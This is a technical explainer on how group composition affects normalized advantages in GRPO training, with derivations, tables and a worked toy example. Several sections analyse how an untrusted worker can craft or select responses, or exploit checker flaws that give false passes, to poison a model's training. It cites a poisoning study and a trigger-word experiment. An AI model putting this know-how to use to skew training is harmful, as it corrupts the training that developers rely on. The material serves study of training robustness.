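# How the make-up of a group can skew normalized advantages in GRPO training

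## How GRPO scores a response against its group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program or a second model rates the attempts, and training makes highly rated attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO and related methods are now common for tasks where a program can check the result, such as math problems with known answers or code with tests.

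For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO scores each one by comparing its reward with the rewards of the whole group. The resulting score, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, and how strongly. Because the advantage depends on the rest of the group, the same correct answer gets a large advantage if the other seven responses are wrong and an advantage of zero if they are all correct.

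Usually one operator samples all the responses from the model being trained, so the make-up of each group is left to chance. Some newer systems have outside machines do the sampling, and the operator may have no reason to trust their owners. Whoever supplies a group's responses then also sets the standard each one is scored against. How far such a participant can push the model depends mostly on the arithmetic of GRPO's scoring rule.

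### The policy gradient and its baseline

A language model gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning calls $\pi_\theta$ the policy. Training aims to raise the average reward $R(y)$, but nobody can differentiate a checker's verdict with respect to $\theta$. The policy gradient gets round the difficulty. The trainer samples a response, works out which change in the parameters would make that response more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward:

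$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more likely. The bracket $R(y) - b$ is the advantage, and $b$ is the baseline, a reference level for the reward. The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

The baseline $b$ reduces noise in the update. Suppose every reward lies between 0.7 and 0.9. With $b = 0$, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, the poor ones almost as strongly as the good ones, so a single batch mostly reinforces whatever the model happened to write. With $b = 0.8$, the update pushes up responses that score above 0.8 and pushes down those that score below it.

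The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged so long as $b$ does not depend on the response. The baseline contributes $b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and that average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \;=\; \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

This proof relies on two conditions. The baseline must not depend on $y$, or it can't be factored out of the sum. The responses must also be sampled from $\pi_\theta$, so that the sampling probability cancels the denominator in $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$. If they come from another distribution $q$, the sum becomes $\sum_y q(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is generally not zero. The baseline then changes the expected gradient as well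 as its variance.

### From a learned critic to a group average

Before GRPO, the standard method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a critic, a second neural network that learns to predict, at each token (a word or fragment of a word), how much reward is still to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. In language tasks, the reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token.

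In *Lecture 4* of a course on reinforcement learning for language models, Lambert estimates that one copy of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory. PPO needs four such networks (the model, the critic, a frozen reference copy and a reward model), which take about 56 gigabytes before adding the working data for training.

There was also evidence that the critic helped little. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained models on human preference data and found that REINFORCE-style training without PPO's extra components beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, across every dataset and base model they tried. They argue that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible continuations, so there is little of the noise that a critic is meant to reduce. Their experiments used learned reward models, not pass/fail checkers,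 so the results support the move to simpler baselines in general more than GRPO in particular.

GRPO puts a small calculation where the critic was. For each question the trainer samples $G$ responses from the current model, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and computes

$$\hat{A}_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, whether it belongs to a useful step or an irrelevant aside. The group's mean reward estimates how well the model currently does on this question. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, puts easy and hard questions on a common scale. *DeepSeekMath* adds that this relative score suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. Its training run used groups of 64 responses and raised a 7-billion-parameter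 model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

The full GRPO objective also limits updates in two ways. It clips how far a single round of updates can change a token's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference model. Neither affects the advantage. As Lambert points out for PPO, the clip has no effect if the trainer makes a single update from each batch, because the model has not yet moved away from the copy that did the sampling. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source implementation, the drift penalty is off by default. With one update per batch and no drift penalty, the advantage alone determines the sign of each response's contribution, and also its size, apart from the way the objective averages over tokens.

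### What the code divides by

The formula in *DeepSeekMath* leaves two details to the programmer. Both can be seen in a group of four responses with one correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean, called mean-centering, gives 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each wrong one.

One detail is what to do when all the rewards are equal. In such a unanimous group the standard deviation is zero and the formula asks for zero divided by zero. Lambert lists this among the bugs that let training run on while the model learns the wrong thing. The usual cure is a small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator, as in the definition that *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from:

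$$\hat{A}_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ in the denominator, a group whose responses all get the same reward has advantages of exactly zero, so the model learns nothing from it. verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, sets $\epsilon$ to $10^{-6}$, while Lambert's teaching code uses $10^{-4}$. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library, documented in *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, skips the division when the standard deviation is exactly zero, which also leaves the advantages at zero.

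With pass/fail rewards, the choice of constant added to the standard deviation hardly matters, because the smallest non-zero standard deviation in a group of eight is about 0.33. It can matter when a judge gives graded rewards that are nearly equal. If the standard deviation is $10^{-4}$, the larger constant halves every advantage, while the smaller one reduces it by about one percent.

The advantages also depend on the choice of standard deviation. The population version divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$ before taking the square root, and the sample version divides it by $G - 1$. In the group of four, the population version is 0.433 and gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. The sample version is 0.5 and gives 1.5 and −0.5.

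*Self-Hinting Language Models* uses the population standard deviation, as does *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). Code tends to call PyTorch's standard-deviation function, which divides by $G - 1$ by default, and verl keeps that default. Lambert's slides give the population formula, but the code in them computes the sample version.

The discrepancy is a factor of $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is 0.87 for a group of four, 0.94 for eight and 0.99 for 64. If every group has the same size, a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it. A library's numbers should still be a little smaller than ones calculated by hand.

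When groups vary in size, some may contain only one response. The standard GRPO routine in verl sets the mean of such a group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so the advantage is the raw reward. A lone correct response therefore gets an advantage of about 1, while two correct responses to the same prompt would get 0 each. Both verl and Hugging Face also let users turn off division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, and Hugging Face has a third setting that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

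### Mean-centering and leave-one-out

The group mean seems to break the first condition on baselines, since it includes the reward of the very response under evaluation. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to work from 2019, avoids the problem by averaging only the other responses:

$$b_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

This baseline does not depend on response $i$, so the gradient estimate stays exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

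The two turn out to be nearly the same thing. Bay and Yearick give the proof in a line. The sum of all the rewards is $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so the group mean is that sum divided by $G$, and subtracting it from $r_i$ leaves

$$r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r) \;=\; \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i)$$

In the group of four, RLOO gives the correct response $1 - 0 = 1$ and each wrong one $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. Mean-centering gave 0.75 and −0.25, three quarters of those values. The bias from including a response's own reward in the mean therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which the learning rate can compensate for. verl computes RLOO by mean-centering the rewards and multiplying by $G/(G-1)$.

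No such constant corrects for the division by the standard deviation, because the divisor is computed from the same few rewards and changes from one group to the next. The division therefore changes how much weight prompts get relative to one another. Bay and Yearick conclude that, of GRPO's two steps, only the division changes the training objective. For pass/fail rewards, its effect has a simple closed form. Removing the division would reduce the influence of group composition but not eliminate it, because mean-centering still makes each response's advantage depend on the other rewards in its group.

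### When other machines fill the group

GRPO suits training across scattered computers because the machines need to exchange very little data. Other forms of distributed training exchange gradients as large as the model, but with GRPO a machine can send just the text of $G$ responses per prompt and leave the rest of the calculation to the receiver. In some systems the receiver is a central trainer, which scores the responses, computes the advantages, updates the model and sends out new weights.

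*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), a study of attacks on decentralized GRPO training, describes a setup with no central node. Each node receives the text generated by all the nodes, computes the rewards and advantages itself, and updates its own model. These models may be identical or different.

Under either arrangement, a worker (a machine that submits responses) does not report its own advantages. It influences them through the text it sends and the group that text is placed in.

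Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways for workers to divide the responses. In a vertical network, each worker takes its own prompts and writes the whole group of responses for each. In a horizontal network, all the workers answer the same prompts, and each writes part of every group. If four workers divide a batch of 32 prompts with 12 responses each, every worker writes 96 responses in both cases. A vertical worker writes all the responses in eight groups and none in the other 24, while a horizontal worker writes three of the 12 responses in all 32 groups.

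Depending on the design of the network, a worker may be free to choose:

- the prompt. Vertical networks in the form that Blagoev and colleagues describe let the worker select it locally, and two workers may even pick the same one. In a horizontal network the prompts are common to all.
- the responses themselves. Nothing in the GRPO formula requires that the text came from the model, since a checker that looks for the right final answer will reward it whoever wrote it.
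- which of its samples to submit. A worker that owes the network eight responses can generate fifty and send the eight it prefers.
- how many slots it fills. A vertical worker has all $G$ by design. A horizontal worker has its allotted share, and workers who collude have the sum of theirs.

Real networks remove some of these freedoms, and which ones depends on the network. A worker that has the reference answers and the scoring program can calculate the reward of each response before sending it, and therefore the composition of any group it fills alone. Without the answers, it has to guess the rewards.

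The second and third freedoms lead to two kinds of manipulated group, those with crafted responses and those with selected responses. A crafted response is one that a person or program wrote, or made by editing a genuine solution, rather than an ordinary sample from the model. A selected response is a genuine sample that the worker picked from a larger set for some property, such as its reward or length.

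Suppose the model solves a problem one time in four. An honestly sampled group of eight responses will contain two correct ones on average. A worker that draws 32 samples will have about eight correct and 24 wrong responses, and it can usually select a group of eight with any number of correct responses from zero to eight, without editing any of them.

Crafting is more powerful than selection because it can add responses to the group that the model would practically never write, while selection can only change the weight of what the model already does. Selection is harder to detect, though. Testing whether the model could plausibly have produced a response can catch some crafted responses but no selected ones, since the model did produce those.

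Both break the second condition behind the policy gradient, that the responses come from the current $\pi_\theta$. The probability ratio in the standard GRPO objective does not correct for this, because it compares the model with an earlier copy of itself, regardless of how the text got into the group.

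## One worker fills a group with pass/fail rewards

In a vertical network, one worker writes all $G$ responses to a prompt. If an automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, the worker affects the advantages only through $k$, the number of responses that pass. Wang, Basu and colleagues emphasize in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) that two groups with the same $k$ get the same advantages, whatever the responses contain and however likely the model was to write them.

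### From the count to the advantage

The rewards add up to $k$, so their mean is $k/G$. Each correct response lies $1 - k/G$ above the mean and each wrong one lies $k/G$ below it. Averaging the squared deviations gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 + \Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\Big(\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

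Dividing the two deviations by $\sigma$ leaves

$$\hat{A}_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

for any group with at least one response of each kind. In a unanimous group every advantage is zero. Mroueh, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), published the formula with the model's probability of success in place of $k/G$. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), derived the version for a count.

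Three test groups of eight responses will serve for comparison from here on:

| Correct responses $k$ | Mean reward | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

These values use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) starts from in its derivation, the correct responses get advantages of 2.47, 0.94 and 0.35.

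The size of the reward for passing doesn't affect the advantages either. If a pass is worth 10 instead of 1, the deviations and the standard deviation both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. Wang and colleagues score responses as +1 or −1 and get the same advantages.

### How much the other seven responses matter

Suppose a worker submits a correct response in a group of eight. The response's normalized advantage is 2.65 if the other seven are wrong, but 0.38 if six of them are correct and one is wrong. The worker can give the same response seven times the advantage by choosing what else goes in the group.

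In a group of size $G$, a correct response's advantage ranges from $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ when only one other response is wrong to $\sqrt{G-1}$ when all the others are wrong. The largest advantage is therefore $G-1$ times the smallest, which is 15 times for groups of 16 and 63 times for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. A wrong response's advantage has the same range with a negative sign. In a group of eight, it goes from −0.38 when only one response is correct to −2.65 when the other seven are all correct.

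The factor of seven comes entirely from mean-centering, which leaves 0.875 in one group and 0.125 in the other. Both are then divided by the same standard deviation, 0.33, as the table shows. Among groups of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation only ranges from 0.33 to 0.50. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports that, for pass/fail rewards in groups of eight, scaling by the group's standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. Graded rewards have no such limit.

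The clip in the GRPO objective has no effect on the first update from a batch, so it does not limit a large advantage. As Wang and colleagues point out, a lone correct response in a group of 16 enters the gradient with its full advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group.

There is a case for this weighting when the model samples its own groups. Mroueh reads a low success rate as a reason to reinforce the rare successes strongly, and a high one as a reason to penalize the remaining failures strongly. Wang and colleagues object that a rare success may be a lucky guess. Blind guessing on a four-option question yields four correct responses out of 16 on average, yet a lone correct response still gets a normalized advantage of 3.87. Both arguments depend on $k$ being evidence about the model. When a worker has picked the responses, $k$ mostly reflects the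 worker's choices, so the case for the weighting no longer applies.

### Why composition cannot flip a sign

A correct response gets reward 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the group's mean reward lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the mean leaves a correct response at zero or above and a wrong one at zero or below. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is positive whenever the rewards differ, preserves these signs. So a correct response never gets a negative advantage, and a wrong one never gets a positive advantage, whatever else the worker puts in the group.

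The argument holds for any two reward values and any positive divisor. It requires only that each response get either the highest or the lowest possible reward, because the mean can't fall outside that range. An intermediate reward can be above or below the mean.

A worker who fills a pass/fail group can enlarge an advantage, shrink it, or set it to zero by making the group unanimous. Unanimity alone is weak evidence of tampering. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write 24,998 groups of eight responses to math problems, and about 65% of the groups were unanimous.

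A group in which every response gets the same reward can still change the model. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. All the advantages were zero, so the updates came only from the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the model soon produced responses of fewer than 80 tokens.

With pass/fail rewards, a correct answer never gets a negative advantage, so a worker can't teach the model to avoid it by surrounding it with better ones. To spread unwanted content, the worker has to put it inside a response that passes the check, as Blagoev and colleagues did in their poisoning experiments.

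### False marks from the checker

The proof concerns the checker's reward, which may not match whether a response is correct. If the checker rejects a correct response, that response gets a negative advantage. If it accepts a wrong one, the model learns to produce it.

If two responses in a group of eight are correct, accurate grading gives each an advantage of 1.73. If one of them answers "0.5" and the checker rejects it because the answer key has "1/2", that response gets −0.38 and the other correct response gets 2.65. The worst case is a group of eight correct responses in which the checker rejects one, because that response gets −2.65 when its advantage should have been zero.

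Every other advantage in the group shifts as well. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds up the absolute shifts across a group. The paper covers responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, but the arithmetic is the same for any false pass. If one response passes falsely in a group that is otherwise all wrong, the paper's formula gives a total shift of 5.29. If the group also has three genuine passes and four failures, the formula gives 3.55. (The paper reports 5.31 and 3.32.) When the researchers flipped 20% of rewards at random, standard GRPO showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps.

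It is less clear how damaging such errors are in general. Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of checker errors in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). In one study, flipping every mark in up to 15% of groups lowered validation reward by less than two points, while flipping the marks of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This fits the arithmetic, since a single flipped mark corrupts the comparison within its group. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the dangerous errors are false passes the model can learn to trigger. In one controlled experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker falsely passed responses with the trigger word "python".

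The direction of the errors depends on the checker:

- Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting. Gupta and Joshi report that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, though at least 99% of what they accept is correct. *TinyV* (2025) looked at the responses that one such checker had marked wrong in a large math dataset and found that 38.5% were in fact correct.
- Code tests more often err by accepting. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

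A worker who knows of a flaw in the checker that causes false passes can use it to get a positive advantage for a wrong response. Choosing the other responses in the group could not do this alone. A worker can also cause false rejections by writing a correct answer in a format that the checker is known to refuse.

Differences between similar checkers matter much less. Xin scored the same groups with four rule-based checkers, and switching from one to another flipped the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between responses in the same group, though Xin notes that the prompt's difficulty may explain part of this.

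### The group-standard-deviation identity

The advantages describe single responses. To find out what a whole group does to the model, one has to add up the gradients. Write $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the score vector of response $i$, the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average score vector of the correct responses and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the wrong ones. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from one group is

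$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, s_i = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

The proof takes three lines. The $k$ correct responses share one advantage, and their score vectors add up to $k\bar{s}_+$, so together they contribute

$$\frac{k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}\;\bar{s}_+ = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\bar{s}_+ = \sigma\,\bar{s}_+$$

In the same way the $G-k$ wrong responses contribute

$$-\frac{G-k}{G}\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}\;\bar{s}_- = -\sigma\,\bar{s}_-$$

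and the sum of the two is the identity. The standard deviation, which GRPO uses as a divisor, ends up as a multiplier. Li, Lan and Qi, in *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), had reached the same form for the clipped GRPO objective four months earlier, with average probability ratios in place of score vectors.

Bay and Yearick set aside the clip and the drift penalty and consider the first update from a batch. Under these conditions, their result follows from algebra that doesn't assume the model wrote the responses, so it also holds for groups whose responses were crafted or selected.

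They also describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update, which is exact only if the contrast $\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-$ has length one, as in their one-parameter example. In a full network, the update's length is $\sigma$ times the length of the contrast. A worker who writes the whole group influences both factors, because $k$ determines $\sigma$ and the texts determine the contrast, including what the model moves away from.

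### One response or a repeated behavior

The multiplier on $\bar{s}_+$ is the total push, the sum of the advantages of the correct responses divided by $G$. It equals $\sigma$, so the test groups have total pushes of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33. To see where it peaks, complete the square:

$$k(G-k) = \frac{G^2}{4} - \Big(k - \frac{G}{2}\Big)^2$$

The right-hand side is largest when $k = G/2$, where the total push is 0.5 for any even group size. Blagoev and colleagues plotted the same quantity for groups of 12 to 32 and also found the maximum at about half the group.

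The advantage of a single correct response behaves differently, falling steadily from 2.65 to 0.38 as $k$ rises from 1 to 7. The two measures answer different questions, and a small extension of the identity shows how they fit together. Suppose that some behavior, such as a phrase or a method of solution, adds the same vector $u$ to the score vector of every response that contains it. If a fraction $f_+$ of the correct responses and a fraction $f_-$ of the wrong ones contain it, the update includes

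$$\sigma\,(f_+ - f_-)\,u$$

If only one correct response shows the behavior, then $f_+ = 1/k$ and the multiplier on $u$ is $\sigma/k$, which is 0.33, 0.125 and 0.047 in the three test groups. The multiplier is therefore largest when no other response is correct. If every correct response shows the behavior, then $f_+ = 1$ and the multiplier is largest when half the responses are correct.

Repeating a correct response increases the total push toward its behavior only up to a point. In a group of eight, four correct copies and four wrong responses produce about 1.5 times the push of one correct response and seven wrong ones. Seven correct copies produce the same push as one. If the behavior appears at the same rate in correct and wrong responses, the upward and downward pushes cancel.

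The worker's gain over an honest group depends on the difficulty of the prompt. If the model solves the problem one time in four, honestly sampled groups of eight have an average total push of 0.38, and an even split raises it by about a third. If the model solves it one time in twenty, the honest average is 0.12, and an even split more than quadruples it. To select an evenly split group on the harder prompt, the worker needs about 80 samples to expect four correct ones, but a worker who crafts the responses doesn't need to draw those samples.

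### A worked example

A toy model with only three possible responses is simple enough to follow through a whole update by hand. The prompt is "What is 15% of 80?" The split answer, with probability 0.1, adds 10% of 80 and 5% of 80 to get 12. The decimal answer, with probability 0.3, multiplies 0.15 by 80 and also gets 12. The wrong answer, 1.2, has probability 0.6.

The model has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. In such a model, the score vector of a response has one minus its own probability in its own place and minus the probability of each other response in the other places. In the order split, decimal, wrong:

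$$s_{\text{split}} = (0.9,\,-0.3,\,-0.6), \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = (-0.1,\,-0.3,\,0.4)$$

A worker submits one split answer and seven wrong ones.

1. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with mean 0.125.
2. The squared deviations are 0.766 once and 0.0156 seven times. They add up to 0.875, which gives a variance of 0.109 and a standard deviation of 0.331.
3. The advantages are 0.875/0.331 = 2.646 for the split answer and −0.125/0.331 = −0.378 for each wrong one.
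4. The split answer contributes $2.646\,s_{\text{split}} = (2.381, -0.794, -1.587)$. The seven wrong ones together contribute $-2.646\,s_{\text{wrong}} = (0.265, 0.794, -1.058)$.
5. The sum is $(2.646, 0, -2.646)$. Dividing by eight gives the update, $(0.331, 0, -0.331)$.

The identity gives the same result at once, since $s_{\text{split}} - s_{\text{wrong}} = (1, 0, -1)$ and $\sigma = 0.331$. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of the split answer rises from 0.10 to 0.16. Other groups containing the split answer have these effects:

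| Group of eight | Change in logits (split, decimal, wrong) | Probability of split answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 split, 7 wrong | +0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.160 |
| 4 split, 4 wrong | +0.50, 0, −0.50 | 0.199 |
| 7 split, 1 wrong | +0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.160 |
| 1 split, 6 decimal, 1 wrong | +0.05, +0.28, −0.33 | 0.112 |

The last group contains six correct responses besides the split answer. The split answer's logit rises one-seventh as much as in the first group, and the decimal method gets most of the credit.

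The toy model also shows that the sign proof applies to advantages but not to probabilities. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.1 for the split answer, 0.8 for the decimal answer and 0.1 for the wrong answer, and receives the group with one split, six decimal and one wrong answer. The split answer still has an advantage of +0.38, and its logit still rises. But the logit of the decimal answer rises six times as much, and the three probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of the split answer falls from 0.100 to 0.085.

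## Graded rewards let a group reverse an advantage

With pass/fail rewards, a worker who fills a group can change the size of a correct answer's advantage but not its sign, because a reward of 1 never falls below the group mean. Graded rewards, such as a judge model's essay score out of ten, a score from a reward model trained on human preferences, or a program's total of partial checks, can fall between the best and the worst. Such a reward can be above or below the group mean, so the rest of the group determines whether training makes the response more or less likely.

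### The same response with opposite signs

Suppose a judge gives a response a reward of 0.6. The table shows this response in two groups of four, one with three lower-scoring responses and the other with three higher-scoring ones.

| | Three others at 0.4 | Three others at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.45 | 0.825 |
| Mean-centered reward of the response at 0.6 | +0.15 | −0.225 |
| Standard deviation | 0.087 | 0.130 |
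| Advantage of the response at 0.6 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Advantage of each other response | −0.58 | +0.58 |

Mean-centering alone causes the reversal. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are still +0.15 and −0.225. RLOO's leave-one-out baseline gives +0.2 and −0.3.

Mean-centering and leave-one-out differ only by a constant factor, so with either one, a response's advantage is positive exactly when its reward exceeds the average reward of the others. Suppose that in a group of eight, one honest response scores 0.6, the other honest responses score 0.4, and a worker can submit responses that score 0.9. The worker must fill three slots to make the 0.6 response's advantage negative. With two slots filled, the other seven responses average 0.54, and with three they average 0.61.

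Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the worker can't push the response at 0.6 down without pushing other responses up. The worker has to supply responses that score higher than 0.6, so if the judge scores accurately, the model is learning from better answers.

A poor response gets a positive advantage if the rest of its group is worse, and worse responses are easy to write. Suppose a grading program gives 0.2 for correct formatting and 0.8 more for the right answer. A well-formatted wrong answer grouped with seven responses that fail both checks gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer in a pass/fail group of eight. If the program checked only the answer, all eight responses would score 0 and have an advantage of 0.

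Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why the sign matters so much. After a small update of step size $\eta$, the response's own term changes its log probability by roughly

$$\eta\,\hat{A}_i\,\lVert s_i \rVert^2$$

where $s_i$ is its score vector. The squared length is never negative, so the sign of the advantage decides the direction. The formula leaves out the terms from the other responses, which can outweigh this one, as they did for the split answer in the toy model.

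### Tiny differences, full-sized advantages

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of graded rewards, just as it does for pass/fail rewards. With the population standard deviation and a negligible $\epsilon$, the squared advantages in any group whose rewards aren't all equal add up to $G$, whether the rewards range from 0 to 1 or from 0.60 to 0.61.

A group with only two different rewards has the same advantages as a pass/fail group, with the higher reward counting as a pass. For example, if one response has a reward of 0.61 and the other seven have 0.60, the first gets an advantage of 2.65. A worker that chooses the other rewards in effect sets the pass mark. In a group of eight, a response with a reward of 0.6 can have an advantage anywhere from −2.65 to +2.65, whereas a correct answer in a mixed pass/fail group always gets between 0.38 and 2.65.

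*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* works through a case that arises without manipulation. It trains models to recommend films, books and music, using titles people suggested in reply to requests on Reddit. One possible reward for a title is the share of those people who named it. If 40 people replied, the possible rewards are multiples of 1/40, or 0.025.

The method compares eight sampled lists position by position. Suppose that at one position, one list has a title that one person named, and the other seven have titles that nobody named. The grid has step $\delta$.

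1. The rewards are $\delta$ once and 0 seven times, so the mean is $\delta/8$.
2. The deviations are $7\delta/8$ once and $-\delta/8$ seven times.
3. The squared deviations add up to $7\delta^2/8$. The sample variance divides this by seven, which gives $\delta^2/8$ and a standard deviation of $0.354\,\delta$.
4. The advantages are $0.875/0.354 = 2.47$ for the one list and $-0.125/0.354 = -0.35$ for each of the others.

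The step $\delta$ cancels, so the list gets an advantage of 2.47 whether one person in 40 named the title or all 40 did. Dividing by a constant instead would make the advantage 40 times smaller when one person named it than when all 40 did. The training code also adds $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ to the standard deviation, which is 0.0088 when one person named the title, and this lowers the advantages by about one percent.

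A single vote out of 40 is also weak evidence. The standard error of a share that small, estimated from 40 people, is about 0.025, which is as much as one vote changes the share. *Many Right Answers* points out that when reward differences are no bigger than the error in estimating them, the normalized advantages keep their full size, but their signs depend on which people happened to reply.

The effect on training varied. One 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the averaged reward and no control on list length, became unstable, and after about 850 steps its divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. With a length control, a 2-billion-parameter model did as well with the averaged reward as with a 0/1 reward for titles that anyone had named. The paper therefore treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

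### One extreme reward

A worker with a single slot cannot choose the other rewards, but one extreme reward changes every advantage in the group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens when one reward $R_j$ changes by $\Delta$ and the rest stay the same. Let $\bar{R}$ and $s$ be the group's mean and population standard deviation before the change.

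1. The mean moves by $\Delta/G$.
2. The variance becomes

$$s_\Delta^2 \;=\; s^2 + \frac{\Delta}{G}\left[\Big(1 - \frac{1}{G}\Big)\Delta + 2\,(R_j - \bar{R})\right]$$

3. For large changes the part proportional to $\Delta^2$ dominates, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to $\Delta$ and approaches $|\Delta|\sqrt{G-1}/G$.
4. The changed response lies about $\Delta(G-1)/G$ from the new mean. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves an advantage close to $\sqrt{G-1}$, with the sign of $\Delta$.
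5. Each other response lies about $-\Delta/G$ from the new mean, so its advantage approaches $1/\sqrt{G-1}$ with the opposite sign.
6. The advantages of two unchanged responses $i$ and $k$ differ by $(R_i - R_k)/s_\Delta$. The numerator is fixed and the denominator keeps growing, so the difference shrinks toward zero.

The value $\sqrt{G-1}$ is also an upper bound on every advantage in any group. If one advantage is $M$, the others must add up to $-M$, so their squares add up to at least $M^2/(G-1)$. The squares of all the advantages add up to at most $G$. Therefore $M^2 + M^2/(G-1) \le G$, which simplifies to $M \le \sqrt{G-1}$.

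In a group of eight, one very high reward pushes that response's advantage toward 2.65 and each of the others toward −0.38, the same values as in a pass/fail group with one correct answer. One very low reward pushes that response's advantage toward −2.65 and each of the others toward 0.38. In either case, the other seven advantages are nearly equal, so they give almost no information about which of those responses is best.

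To measure the loss, Li and colleagues took 5,000 groups of 16 responses that a reward model had scored, and shifted one score at a time by multiples of 1.165, the standard deviation of all the saved scores. The unchanged responses kept 14.5% of the original contrast between their advantages after a shift of four standard deviations, and 3.6% after a shift of 16.

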